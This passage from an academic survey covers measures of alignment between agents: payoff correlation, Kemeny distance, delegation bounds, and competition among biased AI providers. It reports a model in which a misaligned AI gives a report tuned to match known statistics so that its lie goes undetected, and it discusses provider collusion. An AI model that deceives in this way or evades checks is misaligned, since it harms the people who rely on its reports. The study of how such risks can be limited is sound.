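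An average difference gives no such assurance. In the earlier example, an AI values 100 options exactly as a person does, except that it puts the person's worst option first. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average difference in value is 1, but the largest is 100, and it occurs at the option the AI chooses. An agent that maximises its own payoff looks for outcomes it values highly, including any it greatly overvalues from the person's point of view. A limit on the difference that holds for every outcome also holds for the one the AI picks.

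An average payoff difference can support deference if something restricts the AI's choice. Suppose the AI cannot make any outcome more than ten times as likely as it was when someone measured the average. Then the expected difference under its choice is at most ten times that average. This is why the same AI did fairly well for the person when it had to choose from ten random options.

The worst-case limit also has drawbacks. It depends on the units of the AI's reward, so one should first rescale that reward to match the person's as closely as possible. It also assumes that the AI judges correctly what benefits it. The limit is hard to establish, because a sample of situations can show that κ is at least some value but cannot rule out a larger difference elsewhere.

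The limit can also be far higher than the actual loss. For an adviser with a bias of 0.1 and investments between 0 and 1, the two players' payoffs differ by up to 0.2, apart from a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. The limit is then 0.4, which would be a reason not to delegate, but the actual loss is only 0.01. Someone who knows what form the difference takes can safely defer in cases where the largest difference alone would not justify it.

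### An AI that may be aligned or opposed

With some AI systems, a person is unsure whether the system is on their side at all. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it yields 1, treating one who doesn't yields −1, and not treating yields 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment, and can give an AI an additional attribute of each patient, such as the time pattern of an irregular heartbeat. The AI then reports how this attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the designer acts on the report.

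An aligned AI tells the truth. A misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible, but its report must be consistent with the known share of patients who need treatment, or the designer would detect the lie.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and exactly those patients have the attribute. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that no patients with the attribute need treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, which matches the overall rate, so the report passes the check. The designer then treats the 60 per cent who don't need it and gets −0.6 per patient.

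The designer can reduce this risk with an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it picks out just under 20 per cent, a misaligned AI can no longer persuade the designer to treat everyone else. The designer would do so only if at least half of the remaining patients needed treatment, and half of them is more than 40 per cent of all patients. At most, the AI can cause just under 20 per cent of patients to be treated wrongly.

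| Policy | Share of patients singled out | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if it is misaligned | Best policy if the probability of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Hedging | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No trust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These figures assume that the attribute is as informative as possible, which maximizes both how useful an aligned AI is and how harmful a misaligned one is.

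Fudenberg and Liang's main theorem extends this to a population with several known subgroups. As misalignment becomes more likely, the designer moves from full trust to hedging in one subgroup after another, starting with those where the share needing treatment is furthest from half. If the share is 65 per cent in one subgroup and 52 per cent in another, the designer begins hedging in the first when the probability of misalignment reaches 12.5 per cent, and in the second when it reaches about 48 per cent. Hedging in the second subgroup exposes only 4 per cent of its patients to the AI's influence, so it loses nearly all the benefit of an aligned AI. Once the probability passes one half, the designer stops using the AI in every subgroup at once.

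Hedging has no advantage on average in subgroups where fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment. In these subgroups, each patient exposed to the AI adds as much to the possible gain as to the possible loss, so the designer should trust the AI fully if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, and otherwise not at all. A designer who wants to limit the possible loss might still trust it partially. If 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer will accept at most 10 per cent being treated wrongly, the attribute should single out no more than 10 per cent of patients.

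Partial trust becomes more useful if the designer can also limit what the attribute could reveal. Suppose again that 30 per cent of patients need treatment. The designer looks for information that could prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. Even a misaligned AI then cannot direct treatment only to people who don't need it. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, some use of the AI is worthwhile until the probability of misalignment reaches 71 per cent. At 60 per cent, the designer should let the AI select about 8 per cent of patients. All of them need treatment if the AI is aligned, and 24 per cent of them do if it isn't. The expected gain is under 0.01 per patient, and the designer has to be right about what the information could reveal.

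In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, so trust is partial only because the designer is uncertain which is true. They leave partial alignment as an open question. Averages make partial alignment easy to confuse with uncertainty about alignment. An AI that is fully aligned with probability 0.9, and otherwise fully opposed, has an expected payoff correlation of 0.8 with the designer, the same as an AI whose correlation is certain to be 0.8. If the AI is partially aligned, a designer who finds out where the payoffs differ can restrict its choices there and defer to it elsewhere. If the AI might be fully opposed, no type of decision is safe, and the designer can only limit how much depends on its advice.

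### Several AIs with different biases

A person who cannot find one well-aligned AI may be able to use several that are misaligned in different ways. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who must choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several providers offer AIs that have relevant information, and each provider has its own payoffs, which depend on the state and the user's action.

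Their condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' payoffs approximates the user's. If the providers' payoffs are U₁ to Uₖ and the user's is u, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action in every state. The user doesn't need to know the weights. Like Overman and Bayati's assumption, this limits the largest difference. With a single provider, the two results agree: if two rewards are each within κ of a shared one, they are within 2κ of each other, so ε is 2κ and Collina and colleagues' limit on the loss, 2ε, is 4κ.

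Suppose a user has payoff u and two providers have payoffs u + v and u − v. If v is independent of u and has three times its standard deviation, each provider's payoff has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32, with the user's. The correlation between the two providers' payoffs is −0.8. But the average of their payoffs is exactly u, so ε is 0.

Suppose a user needs one of two drugs, A or B, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The user's payoff u is 1 for taking the right drug and 0 for taking the wrong one. The first provider sells A and the second sells B, so v is 1.5 if the user takes A and −1.5 if the user takes B. A user who defers to the first provider's AI always gets A, and one who defers to the second's always gets B. Either way, the user gets the right drug half the time, the same as choosing at random.

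Now suppose each provider first commits to an AI with fixed behaviour, and the user then picks the one whose recommendations are more accurate. If the user doesn't always get the right drug, the two providers' payoffs add up to less than 2, so at least one provider gets less than 1. That provider could switch to an AI that always names the right drug. The user would pick it, and the provider would get 1, because each drug is right half the time and the effects of v cancel out. So in every equilibrium, the user always gets the right drug.

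Collina and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned AI. The weighted mix of their payoffs would therefore not rise if one of them did, and since the mix is always within ε of the user's payoff, the user is missing at most 2ε. They prove versions of this for three ways of using the AIs:

- If the user consults all the AIs and responds optimally, the loss is at most 2ε, provided that a perfectly aligned AI could tell the user which action is best.
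- If the user reports their beliefs honestly and tends to choose better-looking actions without always picking the best, a perfectly aligned AI only has to convey roughly how good each action is. The user may then lose more than 2ε, depending on how inaccurate the estimates are and how random the choice is.
- If the user evaluates the AIs and then uses only the best one, as in the drug example, the loss compared with a perfectly aligned AI is at most 2ε without any further assumption about the information.

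### How likely the biases are to cancel

Collina and colleagues give two reasons to expect the condition to hold. One is that providers compete. In their example, each drug company's AI favours good treatment but also the company's own drug. Every drug has one manufacturer, so the preferences for particular drugs cancel out in the average. But they cancel exactly only if the doctor always prescribes a drug. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, all the companies share a bias against that option. With k companies that each gain an extra 1 from selling their own drug, the average overvalues every drug by 1/k compared with no treatment, and no weighting of the companies can remove the bias they share.

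The other reason is that developers may try to match the user's preferences and miss in different directions. If the errors are independent and average zero, the mean of many AIs' payoffs will be close to the user's. For 100 combinations of action and state, with payoffs between 0 and 1, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 AIs to ensure with 95 per cent probability that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but it is doubtful that AIs trained on similar data have independent errors.

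They tested the condition in three experiments, each time comparing the best single AI with the best weighted mix.

The first experiment used 1,000 moral scenarios. A language model with one prompt stood in for the user, and the same model with 100 rephrasings of the prompt stood in for the AIs. The best mix had an average squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single AI. In the second experiment, the user's payoffs were people's average film ratings. The best mix reduced the error by 71 to 75 per cent, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average of the 100 AIs did worse than the best single one, so the choice of weights mattered. The third experiment compared nine language models with individual respondents to American opinion surveys, and the best mix again came closer than any single model.

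These results show that a mix of misaligned AIs can closely approximate someone's preferences. They are weaker evidence for the guarantee, which depends on the largest error over all actions and states. A mix with a low average error may still have large errors on a few outcomes, and those may be the ones that providers want to bring about. The experiments also measured how models rate things when prompted, which may differ from what the companies that deploy them want users to do.

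### Competition, equilibrium and collusion

Several AIs with opposite biases are not enough if their providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3 and a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's AI gets the judge's payoff if the judge convicts and nothing otherwise, and the defence's AI gets it only if the judge acquits, so the two AIs' payoffs add up to the judge's.

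If each AI acts as though it were the judge's only source, the prosecutor's AI reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence's AI reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. After a report of innocence, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge acquits. The judge's average payoff is 5/3. In equilibrium it would be 2, the same as for always reaching the right verdict.

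Collina and colleagues tested what happens in equilibrium by simulating small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks the best AI. The providers took turns improving their own payoffs until none could gain, and a separate search looked for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, but sometimes did no better. Adding a second provider significantly raised the user's payoff in most cases. The providers calculated their best responses exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real companies would behave this way. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute, and that the assumption of fixed behaviour may become less realistic as AIs adapt over time.

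In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by acting alone, but providers might also make agreements. The weighted-mix condition partly protects the user from such agreements. If an agreement leaves every provider at least as well off as it would be if the user had a perfectly aligned AI, the weighted mix is also at least as high, so the user loses at most 2ε. In the drug example, both providers get 1 when the user always gets the right drug. If the user always takes A, the first provider gets 2 and the second gets −1, so the second would refuse that agreement.

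Payments between providers can remove this protection. With the payoffs above in dollars, the first provider gains only $1 from the agreement, so it cannot cover the second provider's loss of $2. If the first provider's payoffs are tripled, its preferences stay the same, and weights of 1/6 and 1/2 still reproduce the user's payoff exactly, since the weights need not add up to 1. But the first provider now gains $3 if the user always takes A. It can pay the second provider $2.50 to agree, which leaves both better off, while the user gets the right drug only half the time. Rescaling a provider's payoffs therefore doesn't affect whether the condition holds, but it can make collusion profitable.

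The user must also be able to tell which AI is more accurate. In the drug example, if the user notices only accuracy differences of more than 20 percentage points, a provider whose AI is right 80 per cent of the time may keep the user even when a rival offers perfect advice. On questions where people cannot tell good advice from bad at all, a provider cannot win users by being accurate, and the argument that competition leads to honest advice does not apply.

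## Where the measures agree and disagree, and whether alignment comes in degrees

Researchers designed these measures for different purposes, such as predicting how long people bargain and limiting the loss from delegation. The table compares their scores for the four example games, leaving out measures such as K that don't apply to all four.

| Measure | Pure coordination | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies |
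|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's conflict of interest | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Payoff correlation | 1 | −0.03 | −0.69 | −1 |
| Collective alignment | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Distance from a potential game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weight λ needed for cooperation | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Kosoy's score in equilibrium | 1 or undefined | 1, 2/3 or 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Moss's coefficient in equilibrium | 1 or 0.5 | 1, 0.47 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

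Higher numbers mean more alignment, except for conflict, distance and λ, where lower numbers do. The last two rows give a score for each equilibrium of the game.

The five measures that use only payoffs never contradict each other outright here. Each ranks pure coordination first or joint first and matching pennies last. But correlation puts the dilemma close to total conflict, while distance from a potential game puts it level with pure coordination. Correlation also puts the stag hunt halfway between the extremes, while three other measures put it level with pure coordination.

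Correlation and λ rank some other games in opposite orders. The stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 9, 6 and 0 has a lower correlation than the dilemma with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, but stable cooperation requires a λ of 0 in the stag hunt and 1/9 in the dilemma. λ also ranks the zero-sum game in which each player's first choice takes 1 from the other as more aligned than every Prisoner's Dilemma, although its correlation is −1.

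### Four choices behind the disagreements

The measures disagree partly because they depend on different outcomes. Suppose the row player gets 5 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, whatever the column player does. The column player gets 0 or 100 in the top row, and 100 or 1 in the bottom row. The row player will choose the top row and the column player will choose the column that gives 100 there, so both get their best payoff in the table. Axelrod's measure shows no conflict, because it depends only on the best agreements. The correlation between their payoffs is about 0, because it depends on all four cells and the column player's average payoff is about the same in either row.

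Some measures give one number for the pair, and others give one for each direction. The correlation is 0 when neither player can affect the other's payoff, which seems a natural midpoint. It is also 0 in the number-picking game, where B's best choice for itself is best for A, but A's best choice for itself is worst for B. Kosoy's directed score distinguishes the two cases because it is undefined when the players don't affect each other.

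Some measures describe the agents' preferences, while others describe how they act. By Kosoy's score, two prisoners who both keep quiet are fully aligned, and two stag hunters who both go after hares are fully misaligned. Moss's coefficient is also higher for the prisoners, at 0.5 compared with 0.2 for the hunters. None of the measures based only on payoffs rates the example prisoner's dilemma as more aligned than the example stag hunt.

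Finally, some measures assume that the players' payoffs can be compared. Pure coordination and the dilemma have the same potentialness, but doubling the row player's payoffs lowers it more for pure coordination. The dilemma then ranks higher, although nobody's preferences have changed. The doubling doesn't change the correlation in either game.

### Axioms for comparing two rankings

Another approach is to list the properties a measure should have and prove that only one measure has them all. The mathematician John Kemeny did this in 1959 for the distance between two rankings. Kemeny's distance adds 2 for each pair of options that the rankings put in opposite order, and 1 for each pair that only one of them treats as a tie. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, prove that four conditions are enough to single it out:

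- The function is a distance. It is 0 only for identical rankings, it is the same in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route.
- If one ranking lies between two others, the distances along the way add up (betweenness).
- Renaming the options changes nothing (neutrality).
- The smallest distance above 0 is 1.

Kemeny had a fifth condition, that options which both rankings place identically at the top or bottom don't matter, but it follows from these four.

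The main step of the proof shows why all pairs get equal weight. Suppose that swapping the top two of three options moves a ranking a distance c, and swapping the bottom two moves it a distance d. The ranking xyz can become zyx through yxz and yzx, for a total of c + d + c, or through xzy and zxy, for a total of d + c + d. Betweenness requires both totals to equal the distance from xyz to zyx, so c = d. A disagreement about the best option therefore counts as much as one about the worst.

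Neutrality and betweenness are both open to dispute. A measure without neutrality could give double weight to swaps involving one particular option, which would make sense if that option were a catastrophe. Without betweenness, any two different rankings could be the same distance apart.

Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define conflict as the probability that two agents would choose differently from a randomly drawn set of options. If every set contains two options and all pairs are equally likely, this is Kemeny's distance on a different scale. With larger sets, disagreements near the top of the rankings matter more. On the route from xyz through yxz and yzx to zyx, the choice from all three options changes twice, from x to y and then from y to z. Adding up the steps would count that set twice, so Baldiga and Green weaken betweenness by requiring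 distances to add up only along routes where the choice from each set changes at most once. They prove that every distance with this property corresponds to some probability distribution over sets of options.

The next table applies their measure to the players' rankings of the four outcomes in two of the example games.

| Number of outcomes available | Probability of disagreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Probability of disagreement in the stag hunt |
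|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The stag hunt can therefore look half conflicted or free of conflict, depending on which outcomes are available. These figures compare the players' preferences over outcomes but don't account for each player controlling only one of the two choices. They also use only the order of the payoffs, so they don't measure how much the players gain by cooperating or whether they disagree about gambles.

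For utility functions, where the sizes of the differences matter too, Back's *Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (1986) defines closeness without choosing a single measure of distance. It specifies which sequences of utility functions converge to a given one, even when the sets of available options differ along the sequence. If an AI system's utility function converges to a person's in this sense, the limit of the AI's best choices is a best choice for the person. But many distance measures are compatible with the same notion of convergence, and they can give different answers about which of two AI systems is closer to the person now.

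### Axioms for groups

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, study how similar the rankings in a group are. They start with four axioms:

- All members of the group count equally.
- All options count equally.
- When someone swaps two neighbouring options, the effect depends only on how the group ranks those two.
- If the group agrees about everything else, a swap towards the majority's view raises cohesiveness.

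Any measure that satisfies these axioms gives each pair of options a score that rises with the size of the majority preferring one to the other, then averages the scores over all pairs. With two people, who either agree or disagree about each pair, cohesiveness depends only on the share of pairs they rank the same way, which is 1/6 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1/2 in the stag hunt.

There is more choice of measure for larger groups. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz add three further axioms, which leave one free parameter between 1/4 and 3/4. This parameter is the cohesiveness of a group of four in which three people share a ranking and the fourth has the opposite one. It is 1/4 if the effect of a swap is proportional to the majority among the other members, and 1/2 if every swap towards the majority has the same effect. Both rules are plausible, and no axiom that everyone must accept rules out either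 one.

One of the added axioms is that copying the whole group should not change its score. The average agreement between pairs of members violates this. If two people share a ranking and a third has the opposite one, the average is 1/3, but copying each person once raises it to 7/15. The misalignment score that Kierans and colleagues use for populations also violates the axiom, falling from 2/3 to 8/15 if the two rankings count as incompatible goals. Violating the axiom is a fault if the three people are the whole population, but not if they are a sample used to estimate disagreement in a larger population.

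Every measure in the family gives a score of 0 both to a group split into two equal camps with opposite rankings and to a group spread evenly over all possible rankings. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz acknowledge that one could argue that either group is less cohesive. The two camps are each united, but their polarisation may lead to more conflict. In *Do we agree?* (2016), they argue that averaging the distances between pairs of people loses important information, and propose measures that use all the rankings together. A 2010 version of the paper weights pairs of options by importance.

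### Does the payoff table settle the question?

The axioms assume that similarity of preferences comes in degrees. Some people who replied to Turner's question, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, disputed what there is to measure. One participant held that the payoff table determines alignment, because players in a constant-sum game are unaligned and alignment means having common payoffs.

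Turner answered that a partner who responds to a stag hunter by going after a hare is less aligned than one who joins in. This is a poor counterexample if payoffs are utilities, because someone who prefers the hare even when sure of the other's help does not have the payoffs of a stag hunt. A better counterexample is two hunters who both go after hares because they don't trust each other, since they have the same payoffs as hunters who share a stag. The payoff table determines, at most, how far their preferences are aligned.

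Even then, the table doesn't determine which formula to use. Another participant suggested marking each player's best cell for every choice the other could make, then taking the fraction of one player's marked cells that are also marked for the other. A cell marked for both is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The dilemma scores 1/2 because both players would defect, which is little evidence of shared interests. The Battle of the Sexes scores 1, although the players disagree about which of the two cells marked for both is better.

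### Payoffs that already include concern for others

The same discussion includes a more radical objection, that the question is ill-posed. If payoffs are utilities, they already include whatever concern each player has for the other, so there is nothing separate to measure. On this view, alignment makes sense only as a description of how players turn money or other resources into utilities.

Suppose the payoffs in the example dilemma are dollars, and each player values a dollar for the other at half a dollar of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each player and mutual defection 1.5. Exploiting the other player is worth 5, and being exploited is worth 2.5. The correlation between the two players' payoffs is −0.69 in dollars but 0.24 in these utilities. If the players value each other's dollars as highly as their own, the correlation between their utilities is 1.

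The objection is right that one cannot infer a player's concern for others from a table of utilities. Defecting against a cooperator suggests that the player's λ is below 2/3 if the numbers in the dilemma are dollars, but not if they are utilities. Utilities already include any concern for others, so adding a weight λ would count that concern twice.

But two utility functions can be more or less alike, whatever produced them. Players who value each other's dollars as much as their own want exactly the same outcomes, unlike two selfish players. So it makes sense to ask how aligned two players are, as long as one says whether the payoffs are resources or utilities.

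### Degrees that depend on a weighting

A more moderate position is that alignment has degrees only relative to a stated weighting of outcomes or situations. The AI that chooses among 100 options for two people, Ana and Ben, shows how much the choice of weighting can matter. Ana ranks the options as the AI does, except that she puts its favourite, option 100, last. Ben shares the AI's favourite but ranks the other 99 options in reverse.

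By Kemeny's method, Ana disagrees with the AI about only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, and Ben agrees with it about only 99. If the AI chooses from k randomly drawn options, its choice differs from Ana's exactly when option 100 is among them, which has probability k/100. Its choice differs from Ben's whenever option 100 is missing, which has probability 1 − k/100. The AI is therefore better aligned with Ana if it has fewer than 50 options and with Ben if it has more than 50.

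No further fact about the three sets of preferences could settle whether Ana or Ben is closer to the AI overall. We can answer the question for a particular use, because the use determines which options are available.

### Several dimensions

One could also treat alignment as several quantities, as Sourbut and colleagues do with their four measures of alignment and capability. An average of the four would not show why the principals do badly.

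Combining the dimensions is difficult if we only have a ranking on each. Suppose we compare three AI systems, X, Y and Z, by their preferences, their past conduct and their honesty. Their order from most to least aligned is X, Y, Z by preferences; Y, Z, X by conduct; and Z, X, Y by honesty. X beats Y on two of the three dimensions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so going by the majority of dimensions gives no consistent order.

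Voters face this problem in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets certain conditions on people's autonomy and rationality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). Philosophers have applied similar reasoning to similarity itself. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into overall similarity. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013) leaves open the possibility, arguing that one needs additional assumptions about how to measure each aspect. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses the further difficulty that the dimensions of a concept such as democracy or welfare may have different kinds of scale.

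A common purpose can supply the missing assumptions. Sourbut and colleagues' bound on the principals' loss adds terms for misalignment and poor capabilities, which makes sense because both are amounts of the principals' welfare. But a plausible formula can still combine dimensions badly. Farzulla proposed an index of friction between agents, σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α), where σ is what is at stake, ε is missing information and α is alignment. In exploratory experiments with learning agents, the index predicted lost reward less well than a model that gave each factor a separate effect. The experiments used the correlation between the agents' targets as a narrow stand-in for alignment, so they are stronger evidence against this index than against such indices in general.

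### A partial order

A fallback is to count one pair of agents as more aligned than another only if every reasonable measure or weighting agrees. Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* models comparisons of value in a similar way, using what all permissible preference orderings have in common.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's measures have such a common core. Suppose four people rank three options. In one group, three people share a ranking and the fourth has the opposite one, so every pair of options splits them 3 to 1. In a second group, everyone puts the same option first, but they split evenly over the other two. The first group scores between 1/4 and 3/4, depending on the disputed parameter, and the second scores 2/3, so the measures disagree about which group is more aligned. A third group that is unanimous about two pairs and splits 3 to 1 on the remaining pair scores higher than both on every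 measure.

If we match the outcomes of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma cell by cell, the hunters agree on the best outcome in every set of available outcomes where the prisoners do, and in some others. By Baldiga and Green's measure, the hunters are therefore at least as well aligned as the prisoners under any distribution of available sets.

*Beyond correlation* suggests another test. It argues that correlation typically isn't justified by an economic objective, and instead uses functions that treat their variables as complements, so that an increase in one is worth more when the others are high. If we replace each player's payoffs with their ranks from 1 to 4 and weight each cell equally, the average of every such function is at least as high in the stag hunt as in the prisoner's dilemma.

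This agreement disappears if we use the payoffs themselves and allow other weights. When each player independently cooperates, or hunts the stag, less than about 18 per cent of the time, the dilemma has a higher correlation than the stag hunt. Someone who considers such weights reasonable therefore cannot use correlation to rank the two games.

If every weighting were allowed, almost no games could be compared. Putting all the weight on one pair of outcomes makes the correlation 1 if the players rank the pair alike and −1 if they rank it in opposite order, so every mixed game can have either score. The partial order is useful only if there is a reason to exclude most weightings.

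Knowing how an AI system will be used can provide that reason. If it will choose from 10 to 20 of the 100 options, drawn at random, it has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disagreeing with Ana and an 80 to 90 per cent chance of disagreeing with Ben. It is therefore better aligned with Ana on every remaining weighting. If it will choose from 40 to 60 options, it is better aligned with Ana on some weightings and with Ben on others, so the partial order does not rank the two.
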